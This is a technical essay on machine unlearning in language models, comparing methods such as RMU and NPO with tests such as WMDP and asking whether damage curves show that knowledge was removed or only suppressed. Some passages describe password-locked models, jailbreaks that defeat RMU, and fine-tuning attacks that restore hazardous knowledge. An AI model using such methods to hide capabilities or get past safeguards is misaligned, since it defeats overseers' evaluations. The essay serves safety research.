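# Damage curves as evidence of how a safety intervention works

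## Unlearning and the tools used to test it

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Early work on language models focused on privacy. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) sought an efficient way to honour a person's right to have their data deleted. Safety researchers then applied the idea to knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Unlearning usually damages some related knowledge too, and a plot of that damage, called a damage curve, may provide evidence of what the intervention did inside the model.

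Such evidence is needed because different unlearning methods can produce nearly the same test score. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The model originally answered 70% of the questions on a four-option biology test correctly. After an unlearning method called RMU, it answered 26% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Three other methods, which work in quite different ways, brought the score to 24%, 25% and 26%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the original model scored 64% and the four altered models scored between 52% and 61%.

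The biology score fits several explanations. The knowledge may be gone (removal), present but unexpressed (suppression), hidden under added noise (obfuscation), or out of reach because the intervention broke something more general that the model needs to answer (representation disruption). The explanation may differ between the four models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, still lists as unresolved whether current methods remove knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it.

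### What unlearning changes

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which receives a list of numbers for every token and passes on a revised list. These numbers are called activations, or in many papers representations or hidden states, and they exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer revises its list, and Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is used. A model's knowledge is therefore stored in its weights and appears in the activations when the model processes text.

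Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of text. A loss function measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants, and each training step uses the gradient of the loss to move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss function. They use a forget set, which holds material the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds material it should keep. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set.

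That retain set is deliberately far from the target. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected harmless biology papers for the purpose but chose general Wikipedia text instead, because training on material so close to the forget set could restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. As a result, nothing in the training marks where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. How much related knowledge is lost along with the target depends on the method and on how the model stores that knowledge.

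### How the methods work

Gradient ascent is about the simplest recipe there is. Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in the training text, and Jang and colleagues ran the same procedure in reverse on the text to be forgotten. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent then minimises

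$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of the forget text approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing weights that other knowledge also uses, long after the forget text has become improbable. To counter this, gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the total loss as $L_{\text{GA}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

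Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the ascent itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original gave it. NPO minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

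with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating this yields the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so both methods take the same first step. With $\beta = 1$, once a text has become a tenth as likely as it was, the multiplier is down to about 0.18, and it shrinks toward zero from there. NPO mostly leaves a text alone once it has made that text improbable.

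NPO works on the model's outputs, whereas representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on its activations, a contrast that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws. RMU picks a random direction and trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, forget-set text always produces activations near a single meaningless point along that direction. Activations for retain-set text have to stay where they were. With $h_\theta$ for the activations at the chosen layer and $h_0$ for those of the original model, the loss is

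$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes the target as $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random unit vector and $c$ is a constant. Che and colleagues let RMU change only the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7 of Llama. In an early version of their paper, Li and colleagues used a less arbitrary target. They took the difference between the activations for a prompt calling the model a novice at some topic and a prompt calling it an expert, and pushed the activations along that difference.

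Representation rerouting penalises the cosine similarity between the model's new and original activations on dangerous text, instead of training the activations toward a fixed target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed it to stop harmful outputs in general, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and Che and colleagues applied it to biology. The similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and there is no penalty at or below 0. The new activations can therefore point anywhere, as long as they no longer resemble the original ones. Early in training, nearly all the weight is on this penalty, and by the end, half is on keeping activations on the retain set close to their original values.

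Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains a model to imitate an ignorant version of itself. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) run each forget-set passage through the original model three times: plain, with a prefix such as "As an expert in bioweapons:", and with the matching novice prefix. They multiply the plain probability of each next token by the ratio of its novice to expert probability, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength. Suppose a technical term has a plain probability of 0.4, an expert probability of 0.6 and a novice probability of 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, its new weight is $0.4 \times 0.1/0.6$, or about 0.07, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The altered model then learns to match these adjusted predictions on the forget set and the original predictions on the retain set. Because the target is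 a whole distribution over plausible words, ELM is meant to produce a model that still writes fluently about the topic while knowing nothing about it.

Che and colleagues tested three further methods. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains the model so that its activations on harmful text look like random Gaussian noise. RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU+LAT) runs RMU while an adversary disturbs the activations on the forget set. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) uses projections to flatten certain directions in the activations, chosen to harm performance on the forget set as much as possible and the model's other outputs as little as possible.

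Tampering attack resistance (TAR) is meant to make it harder for anyone who holds a model's weights to fine-tune lost knowledge back in. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) start with a model that already has a safeguard. At each training step, they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous material, measure how the attacked model performs, and adjust the pre-attack weights to make the attack less effective. For dangerous knowledge, the loss is lower when the attacked model's predictions stay spread over many tokens. A separate term protects general ability. Because TAR trains a model to resist retraining, slow recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing than it would be in other models.

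Developers can also filter the data, deleting dangerous documents before training. This is not unlearning in the strict sense, and applying it to an existing model means paying for the whole training run again, which Gandikota and colleagues give as its main drawback. Its advantage is that the weights never held the information in the deleted documents, unless other documents contained it too.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by intention, with gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression. This classification helps when choosing a method, but a method designed to remove knowledge may still only hide it.

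### The WMDP and MMLU tests

The biology test in the opening case comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues built. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions based on this, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions serve as a proxy by covering its precursors, neighbours and components. The early version had 4,157 questions; Tamirisa and colleagues give 3,668, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) divides a set of that size into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

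Li and colleagues score a model by comparing the values it gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the letter with the highest value as its answer. This is a limited test of what the model knows. A model that always picked B would score about 25% if the right answers were spread evenly over the letters, even with all its knowledge of biology intact.

Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. They want the WMDP score to fall and the MMLU score to hold steady. The pairing is still standard, and *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use it. *UnlearningSoup* also merges the biology and cybersecurity scores into a single number. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and general ability into one "unlearning score". They take the drop on WMDP, subtract the drop in general ability,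 and divide by the gap between the original WMDP score and chance. A score of 1.0 means the model is guessing on the forgotten topic and has lost nothing elsewhere.

A WMDP score and an MMLU average leave nearly all the knowledge between the two tests unmeasured. They cannot show whether a model that has unlearned anthrax also loses its grasp of flu, vaccines and basic immunology, which is the question Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) ask in *RippleBench*. MMLU includes virology, but if accuracy there fell from 50% to 25% and nothing else changed, an average that counted all 57 subjects equally would drop by less than half a point. Li and colleagues did report a few nearby subjects separately, among them virology and college biology. That helps, but a handful of subjects with no measured distance from the target is not enough to draw a damage curve.

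The pair of scores also comes from a single point in unlearning. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of each model at even intervals during unlearning and reported headline scores for the best one. Two methods could end with the same pair of scores even if their scores changed very differently along the way.

### Ablation, probes, relearning and the retrained control

Four other tools recur in this field, and each gives a view that test scores do not.

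Ablation means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting the output of some neurons to zero, and measuring what fails. (Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for leaving out one ingredient of a method to see whether it mattered, which is a different exercise.)

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained theirs to pick the right option out of four from the activations alone, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, and tested it on the other half, layer by layer. If a probe succeeds on questions that the model gets wrong, the model still contains the information. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a simple classifier can miss information that has a complicated form.

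Relearning means training an unlearned model further to see how much of the lost performance returns. Che and colleagues trained on papers from the forget set, harmless biology papers and general Wikipedia text, in batches of 64 to 400 examples. A model that recovers after training on papers from the forget set may have learned the facts again. That explanation is much less plausible if the model recovers after training on a few hundred Wikipedia passages.

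A retrained control is a comparison model trained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define unlearning as successful when the model behaves like this control, as if it had never seen the material. The control also gives a more accurate baseline for ignorance than the 25% chance score, because a model that never read about dangerous pathogens might still use general biology to rule out some wrong options. Training a control is practical for small artificial tasks such as TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, because a model learns the facts in fine-tuning and researchers can fine-tune a second model without some of them. For knowledge that a large model absorbed over its whole training run, the control requires another training run, which is expensive.

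Without a retrained control, researchers have to reason from the damage, which they can plot against three variables. The first is each test question's distance from the forgotten topic, by a stated measure such as the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The second is the strength of the intervention, such as the number of training steps or the weight given to the forget loss. The third is the amount of later retraining. The question is whether the shapes of these curves, alone or together, can show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights rather than suppressed, hidden by noise, or made inaccessible by general damage.

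## Removal, suppression, obfuscation and disruption

A damage curve can help distinguish these four mechanisms only if each is defined independently of the curve. Removal has the most precise definition, and the other three are easiest to define by how they fall short of it.

### Removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and every book and web page in the training data gave that year. Training would then have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning removes the fact, that difference disappears, and someone who inspects the unlearned weights cannot tell which year the training data gave. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning process. The condition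 is

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For a question with two equally likely answers it runs from 0 to 1 bit. If someone could name the right year from the weights 90% of the time, at least 0.53 bits would remain. Removal can therefore be partial, and the survey by Shankar and colleagues has a middle level, "representation-level attenuation", for knowledge that unlearning has weakened without eliminating.

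A score below chance breaks the condition just as a high score does. Suppose an unlearning method pushes the probability of "1948", the correct answer, far below that of "1949". The model gets the question wrong every time, but anyone who knows how the method works can recover the answer by picking the year with the unusually low probability.

Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. For example, a model that has lost the World Health Organization's founding date should still be able to use general knowledge to rule out that the organization is a million years old. They also had to filter WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, before using it, because many of its questions test skills or draw on the same facts as other questions.

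### Knowledge that stays in the weights

Suppression leaves the information and a working route from question to answer in the weights, but adds something that stops the model from giving the answer. One example is fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about one author. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent, though designed to remove knowledge, does much the same. They cite an experiment in which placing a forgotten question next to an ordinary one made the model fail the ordinary one too. They also describe how, after unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the activations for retained authors stay close to those for authors the model has never seen, while the activations for forgotten authors move far away. If the model had lost the material, its activations for forgotten authors ought to stay close to those for unseen authors too.

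Obfuscation also leaves the information in place, but hides it among noise or false associations. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, represent a model's knowledge as a graph, where an edge labelled "born in" joins Wilhelm Wattenbach to Rantzau. Obfuscation adds edges to Berlin and Vienna without removing the original one. To detect this, they use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. A model that has unlearned the birthplace should be as uncertain as one trained without it. If a model trained without it would give 20 plausible towns equal probabilities, its entropy would be 4.3 bits. A model that gives Berlin 50%, Vienna 30% and Rantzau 20% has an entropy of only 1.5 bits, and it can still answer Rantzau when a question rules out Berlin and Vienna.

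This test can catch false answers but can miss noise. RMU scrambles the activations on a topic, so a model's answers may be close to random while its weights still hold the facts. A related problem arises with the method Sun and colleagues propose, which trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. This training rewards high entropy, so high entropy afterwards doesn't show whether the fact was removed.

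Someone can recover suppressed knowledge by lifting the block, for instance with the right prompt, and obfuscated knowledge by cancelling the noise or excluding the false answers. The distinction is blurry in practice, because adding noise only on dangerous text requires a mechanism for recognising that text, and that mechanism is a kind of block.

Representation disruption damages internal features that many pieces of knowledge share, such as those a model might use to parse protein names or compare four answer options. Scores fall on the target and on everything else that relies on those features. The target fact may still be in the weights but inaccessible. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes a possible spectrum between targeted unlearning and this kind of unintended loss. If only virology questions use the damaged features, disruption will look like selective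 loss of virology knowledge.

### Matching a retrained model

The standard in much of the literature is instead a match with the retrained control, which a model can achieve while still retaining the fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that are both called unlearning. "Untraining" aims to match a model retrained without the listed examples. "Unlearning", in the paper's sense, aims to match a model retrained without any example of the concept, listed or not. If the original model would have predicted every listed example correctly without training on it, perfect untraining leaves the model unchanged.

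The gap is probably wide for hazardous biology. A model retrained without the 1,600 papers in Che and colleagues' forget set could learn much of the same material from other papers and textbooks. A control model for dangerous knowledge therefore has to lack the whole concept, but Triantafillou and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to list every example of a concept. For very general abilities, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

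Some methods cannot reliably match a retrained model at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two linear models that learned the same data in a different order, so that their weights differ by $\Delta_0$. Gradient ascent on the squared error over $k$ forget examples $X$, with step size $\eta$, changes the difference at each step to

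$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)\Delta_{t-1},$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. The bracket stretches the difference in every direction that the forget examples span. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

Language models showed the same dependence on training history. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset, a set of safe refusals. After one pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of those refusals had dropped by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. So an intervention of the same strength can do very different amounts of damage to models trained on identical data. The proof covers only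 methods that rely entirely on the forget set, which excludes RMU.

Retraining can also teach a model a feature that the original did not learn. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this for a small network whose inputs carry two signals. One is a shortcut that always agrees with the correct label, and the other is the product of two numbers. Suppose that this product equals 0.01 times the label in 99% of the data and −0.99 times the label in the remaining 1%. Its average agreement with the label is $0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$, so a network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and ignores the product. Deleting the 1% makes the product informative, so a retrained network learns to use it, and the shortcut's relative strength shrinks toward zero. The proof holds however small the deleted fraction is.

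To match retraining here, an unlearning method would have to build a new feature as well as weaken an old one. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the two, but can take almost as long as retraining from scratch. Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier after deleting 20% of its training data, and none closely reproduced the retrained model's features on the deleted images. They chose the numbers in the proof so that the signals cancel exactly, and they tested no language models, so it is unclear how often language models switch features this way.

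A network that kept its shortcut would still satisfy Deeb and Roger's condition, as long as nothing about the deleted facts could be recovered from its weights. Removal in their sense may only require taking things out of the network, whereas matching a retrained model sometimes requires adding something new. A difference between an unlearned model and its retrained control is therefore not, by itself, a sign of leftover knowledge.

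### Failure to elicit the answer

A third standard is whether prompting alone can recover the ability. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) calls an ability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can. By this standard, RMU and NPO erase abilities, while circuit breaking (Zou and colleagues' representation rerouting) conceals them. Dingeto supports this classification with a readout of the model's activations, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the "erased" knowledge.

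RMU therefore counts as erasure by Dingeto's standard but as hiding by Deeb and Roger's, because they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy by retraining unlearned models on other facts. An RMU model also differs from one trained from scratch without the removed data. There is no reason to expect a model that had never read a set of biology papers to map all of them to one arbitrary point.

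Even a conclusion that knowledge was erased is fragile, because it requires every possible prompt to fail to recover that knowledge, and nobody can try them all. Deeb and Roger point to hand-written jailbreaks that defeated RMU after it had withstood many automated attacks. If those jailbreaks recovered the target knowledge, RMU conceals knowledge by Dingeto's standard too.

### How the taxonomies differ

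Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to matching a model retrained without a specified dataset. They divide the other work that goes by the name into likelihood suppression, representation obfuscation, knowledge editing, refusal training and filters applied while the model runs. The same three methods end up under very different labels in different papers:

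| Method | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Dingeto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Removal | Suppression | Removal | Not classified |
| NPO | Removal | Suppression | Obfuscation | Erasure |
| RMU | Suppression | Obfuscation | Not classified | Erasure |

Much of the disagreement comes from classifying methods by different criteria. Ren and colleagues classify them by intention, as do Yoon and colleagues, who call a method unlearning only if it has been compared to a retrained model. Dingeto classifies them by what prompting can recover.

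Sun and colleagues' label for NPO looks wrong even by their own definition. They describe NPO as raising the probability of false statements relative to true ones, but its loss function contains only the forget text and no false statements. The probability taken from the forget text must go elsewhere, and Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that with gradient ascent and NPO it can go to paraphrases of that text, which still reveal the answer.

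A damage curve would have to show what happened to a particular fact in a particular model, and we can't determine that from any of these labels. Yoon and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that one system may combine several.

### Hard cases

A deleted fact may still follow from facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can infer the deleted fact. Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but mutual information includes probable inferences as well as certain ones, so the information is still in the weights. Yet a model retrained without the single sentence that states the deleted fact would also contain the other two facts,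 so the unlearned model could match it perfectly.

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows, by a fixed set of rules, from anything the model has kept. This requires breaking every chain of reasoning that leads to the fact, and there is usually a choice of which link to break. In their test set of 100 invented people, more than half of the facts could be unlearned by deleting any one of 6 to 17 minimal sets of facts. The four methods they tested either left too much supporting knowledge in place or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, report that the model forgets more deeply and stays useful when they deliberately select supporting facts to unlearn. Removing a fact that can be deduced from others therefore involves some loss close to the target, and a damage curve that dips only at the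 target would be evidence against removal.

A password-locked model answers properly only when the prompt contains a certain password. An evaluator without the password might try thousands of prompts and find nothing, but the weights still contain the knowledge, so this is suppression. Information can be removed from the model, however, if part of it is a key kept elsewhere. Suppose the weights store a one-bit answer, flipped or not according to a coin toss, and the only record of the toss is on paper. The stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answer is, so the mutual information between them is zero. The model alone has lost the fact, although anyone with the paper can restore it. When a long text is encrypted with a short key, some mutual information remains because unlimited computing power could try every key, but nobody may be able to extract it in practice.

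A probe might also read the answer from a middle layer when no later layer uses it. The answer has not been removed, since the activations depend on the weights, but there may be no prompt that elicits it. Dolgova and colleagues show why such unused information can still matter, because two networks can give identical outputs from different features and then diverge after a single gradient step on their final layers.

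In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) try to measure what is left after unlearning by comparing a model's activations before and after it. They call information found in both sets of activations "residual knowledge" and information found only in the original set "unlearned knowledge". The information they measure is about whether a text belonged to the forget set, which is different from the $Y$ in Deeb and Roger's condition. A model's activations could carry this information even if the model couldn't recall anything the text said.

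A failed probe is only weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models that attackers can still jailbreak. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that methods that erase a concept from activations may guarantee success only against a chosen class of probe, such as linear classifiers.

One intervention can also combine two mechanisms. When Dingeto used RMU to unlearn cybersecurity alone, the readout for biology and chemistry weakened too, though less than the one for cybersecurity. The most likely explanation is a targeted effect plus some general disruption, in which case both contribute to the drop for cybersecurity. A mechanism therefore describes an intervention's effect on a particular fact, and a single label for the whole intervention can be misleading.

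### Which distinctions matter for safety

If a company keeps a model's weights private and the public can only send prompts, safety may require only that prompting fails. Ren and colleagues think suppression could be enough in many deployments, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal. Deeb and Roger still prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate.

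Once a model's weights are public or stolen, anyone can fine-tune it, so the important distinction is between removal and everything else. If the knowledge survives, whether it is suppressed or obfuscated makes little difference to the danger. That distinction mainly helps researchers explain a result and choose the next test.

Disruption matters for safety because it impairs the model's useful abilities and can make dangerous knowledge look absent when it is only inaccessible. Someone who later fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose might repair the shared features and unintentionally restore access to that knowledge.

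Matching a retrained model is most relevant to privacy and copyright, where the complaint is that a developer used certain data at all. It is a poor goal for hazardous knowledge if the forget set is only a sample of the dangerous material. A model can behave exactly as if it had never seen certain papers and still explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous if it learned the same method from other sources.

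## What a damage curve measures and what each mechanism predicts

### The definition

RippleBench, a benchmark that sorts biology questions by their distance from a forgotten topic, is built on a simple subtraction. Write $\theta$ for the original model, $\theta'$ for the altered one and $U(\theta, z)$ for a model's score on questions about a concept $z$. Rinberg and colleagues define the "knowledge-delta" for that concept as

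$$\Delta(z) = U(\theta, z) - U(\theta', z).$$

A model that answered four of five influenza questions correctly before unlearning and three afterwards has a delta of 0.2 for influenza. Each point on the damage curve is the average delta of all concepts at the same distance $x$ from the target $z_0$:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(z) \mid d(z_0, z) = x\right].$$

Besides embedding similarity, $d$ can be almost any numerical measure, such as the number of steps between two entries in a knowledge graph or an article's rank in a list of search results. It doesn't have to be symmetric.

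This definition covers distance only. To extend it, let the altered model depend on the strength $s$ of the intervention and the amount $r$ of later retraining:

$$D(x, s, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta, z) - U(\theta_{s,r}, z) \mid d(z_0, z) = x\right].$$

A distance curve varies distance while holding strength $s$ fixed and $r = 0$. A strength curve increases $s$ at a fixed distance, and a relearning curve increases $r$ at a fixed distance and strength. The value of $r$ means little without a description of the retraining data.

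The strength of an intervention has no common unit across methods, so fifty steps of gradient ascent can't be compared directly with fifty steps of RMU. One way around this is to plot the loss on neighbouring topics against the loss on the target. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) does something similar with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. It takes the logarithm of the factor by which perplexity grew on some other text, and divides it by the same quantity for the forget set. A ratio of 0 means no damage on the other text, and a ratio above 1 means more damage there than on the forget set.

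A damage curve also depends on the choice of baseline. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) compares the unlearned model with a control retrained without the forget set, instead of with the original model. Suppose the original scores 80% on a neighbouring topic, the control 74% and the unlearned model 60%. Of the 20 points lost, 6 come from never having seen the forget set and 14 are collateral damage. A curve measured from the original model combines these losses, and they can't be separated without a control.

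### Why damage need not follow meaning

Gradient ascent has no access to the distance between topics. It changes the weights in whatever direction raises the loss on the forget set, and another question suffers to the extent that it depends on the same weights in the same way. For a single ascent step of size $\eta$ on a forget example $f$, the loss on another example $x$ changes by

$$L_{\text{new}}(x) - L_{\text{old}}(x) \approx \eta\, \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla L(f).$$

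The approximation leaves out a term of order $\eta^2$, as *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced this kind of calculation, known as TracIn, to find which training examples helped or hurt a given prediction. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to unlearning. To first order, the loss on $x$ rises along with the loss on $f$ if the dot product is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. When the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, an ascent step that adds 1 to the loss on $f$ adds about 0.3 to the loss on $x$.

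Within one weight matrix, the overlap is a product of two factors. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) write the weight update as a sum over tokens of the outer product of an input activation $a$ and an output gradient $g$. For two tokens, the dot product of these contributions is $(a \cdot a')(g \cdot g')$. Two questions therefore interfere when they produce both similar activations at a layer's input and similar gradients at its output. If the first similarity is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the overlap is 0.09.

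The first factor is often large for reasons unrelated to the topic. Sondej and colleagues found the 50 directions in which the activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B varied most on hazardous biology text. Those directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text from the same field. When the team translated such directions into vocabulary, they got words like "virus" and "RNA", but also "the" and "in".

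A striking example comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They computed the update that would make a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the updates for other sentences:

| Sentence | Similarity to the update for "Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
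| The same fact about France, in German | 54% |
| The same fact, in Russian | 16% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The same fact, in Portuguese | 4% |

The Portuguese sentence is at distance zero when distance is measured by meaning, yet its overlap is smaller than that of a fact about salt. These overlaps are similarities between updates, not losses measured after unlearning.

Research on knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of deleting it, partly supports this. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, changed facts such as Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and checked whether related answers changed too. The cosine between the two facts' gradients predicted this well, with correlations up to 0.85. A statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so a model edited to make DiCaprio Syrian also completed "is not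 a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a fact in English and in Chinese had a cosine near zero. But the correlation disappeared for facts that should have stayed the same, which are the facts that matter for a damage curve. One possible reason is that the editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, write a new association into chosen layers instead of taking plain gradient steps. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does report more unwanted changes when the edited fact lies closer to such facts in the edited layer, though this is also only a correlation.

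Semantic distance is still a usable but noisy stand-in for overlap. Su and colleagues tried to predict damage before any unlearning took place. When they used only the distance between the centres of the two sets of texts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. Adding dozens of other text features, such as length and vocabulary, raised the correlation to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO, but UNDIAL's was almost unchanged at 0.59.

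The same overlap can also produce different damage under different methods. Chen and colleagues work out the least harmful update that still raises the forget loss by a required amount $Q$, when the update can have length at most $R$. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients on the forget and retain sets, and $g_\perp$ for the part of $g_r$ at right angles to $g_f$, the change in retain loss when the two goals conflict is

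$$\frac{Q\,(g_r \cdot g_f)}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2} - \lVert g_\perp \rVert \sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\lVert g_f \rVert^2}}.$$

With gradients of length 1, $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.6$, plain ascent damages the retain set by 0.6 times the cosine between the gradients, which is 0.30 at a cosine of 0.5, 0.48 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.9. The best update improves the retain set at 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 0.8 and damages it by 0.19 at 0.9. So a careful method could produce a damage curve that is flat over most of its range and rises steeply near the target, without any difference in how the model stores the knowledge. The method protects only material that the retain set represents.

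All of this concerns a single step, but unlearning takes many. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives some reason to expect the pattern of overlaps to last. It tracks a closely related table of gradient products between examples while language models are fine-tuned, and finds that the table's direction stays nearly the same, with a cosine above 0.99 to the initial table. But the size of the products can change, and gradient ascent can push a model much further than ordinary fine-tuning does.

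Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, computed such products at every step while a Llama-2-7B model unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. The products were near zero at first and became enormous between roughly steps 20 and 40, for both the retained data and the forget set. Wang and colleagues attribute this growth to a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the forgotten token. That somewhat overstates the effect, because the gradient of $p$ itself shrinks as $p$ falls. The gradient with respect to the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) has size $1 - p$, which still grows about a hundredfold as $p$ drops from 0.99 to 0.01. Measuring the products at the first step therefore badly underestimates later damage to well-learned text.

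### Six ways to damage a small memory

A toy example makes the predictions exact. It is an illustration, not a model of any real system, though it has a respectable history. A linear associative memory stores each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer), and adds up their outer products in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

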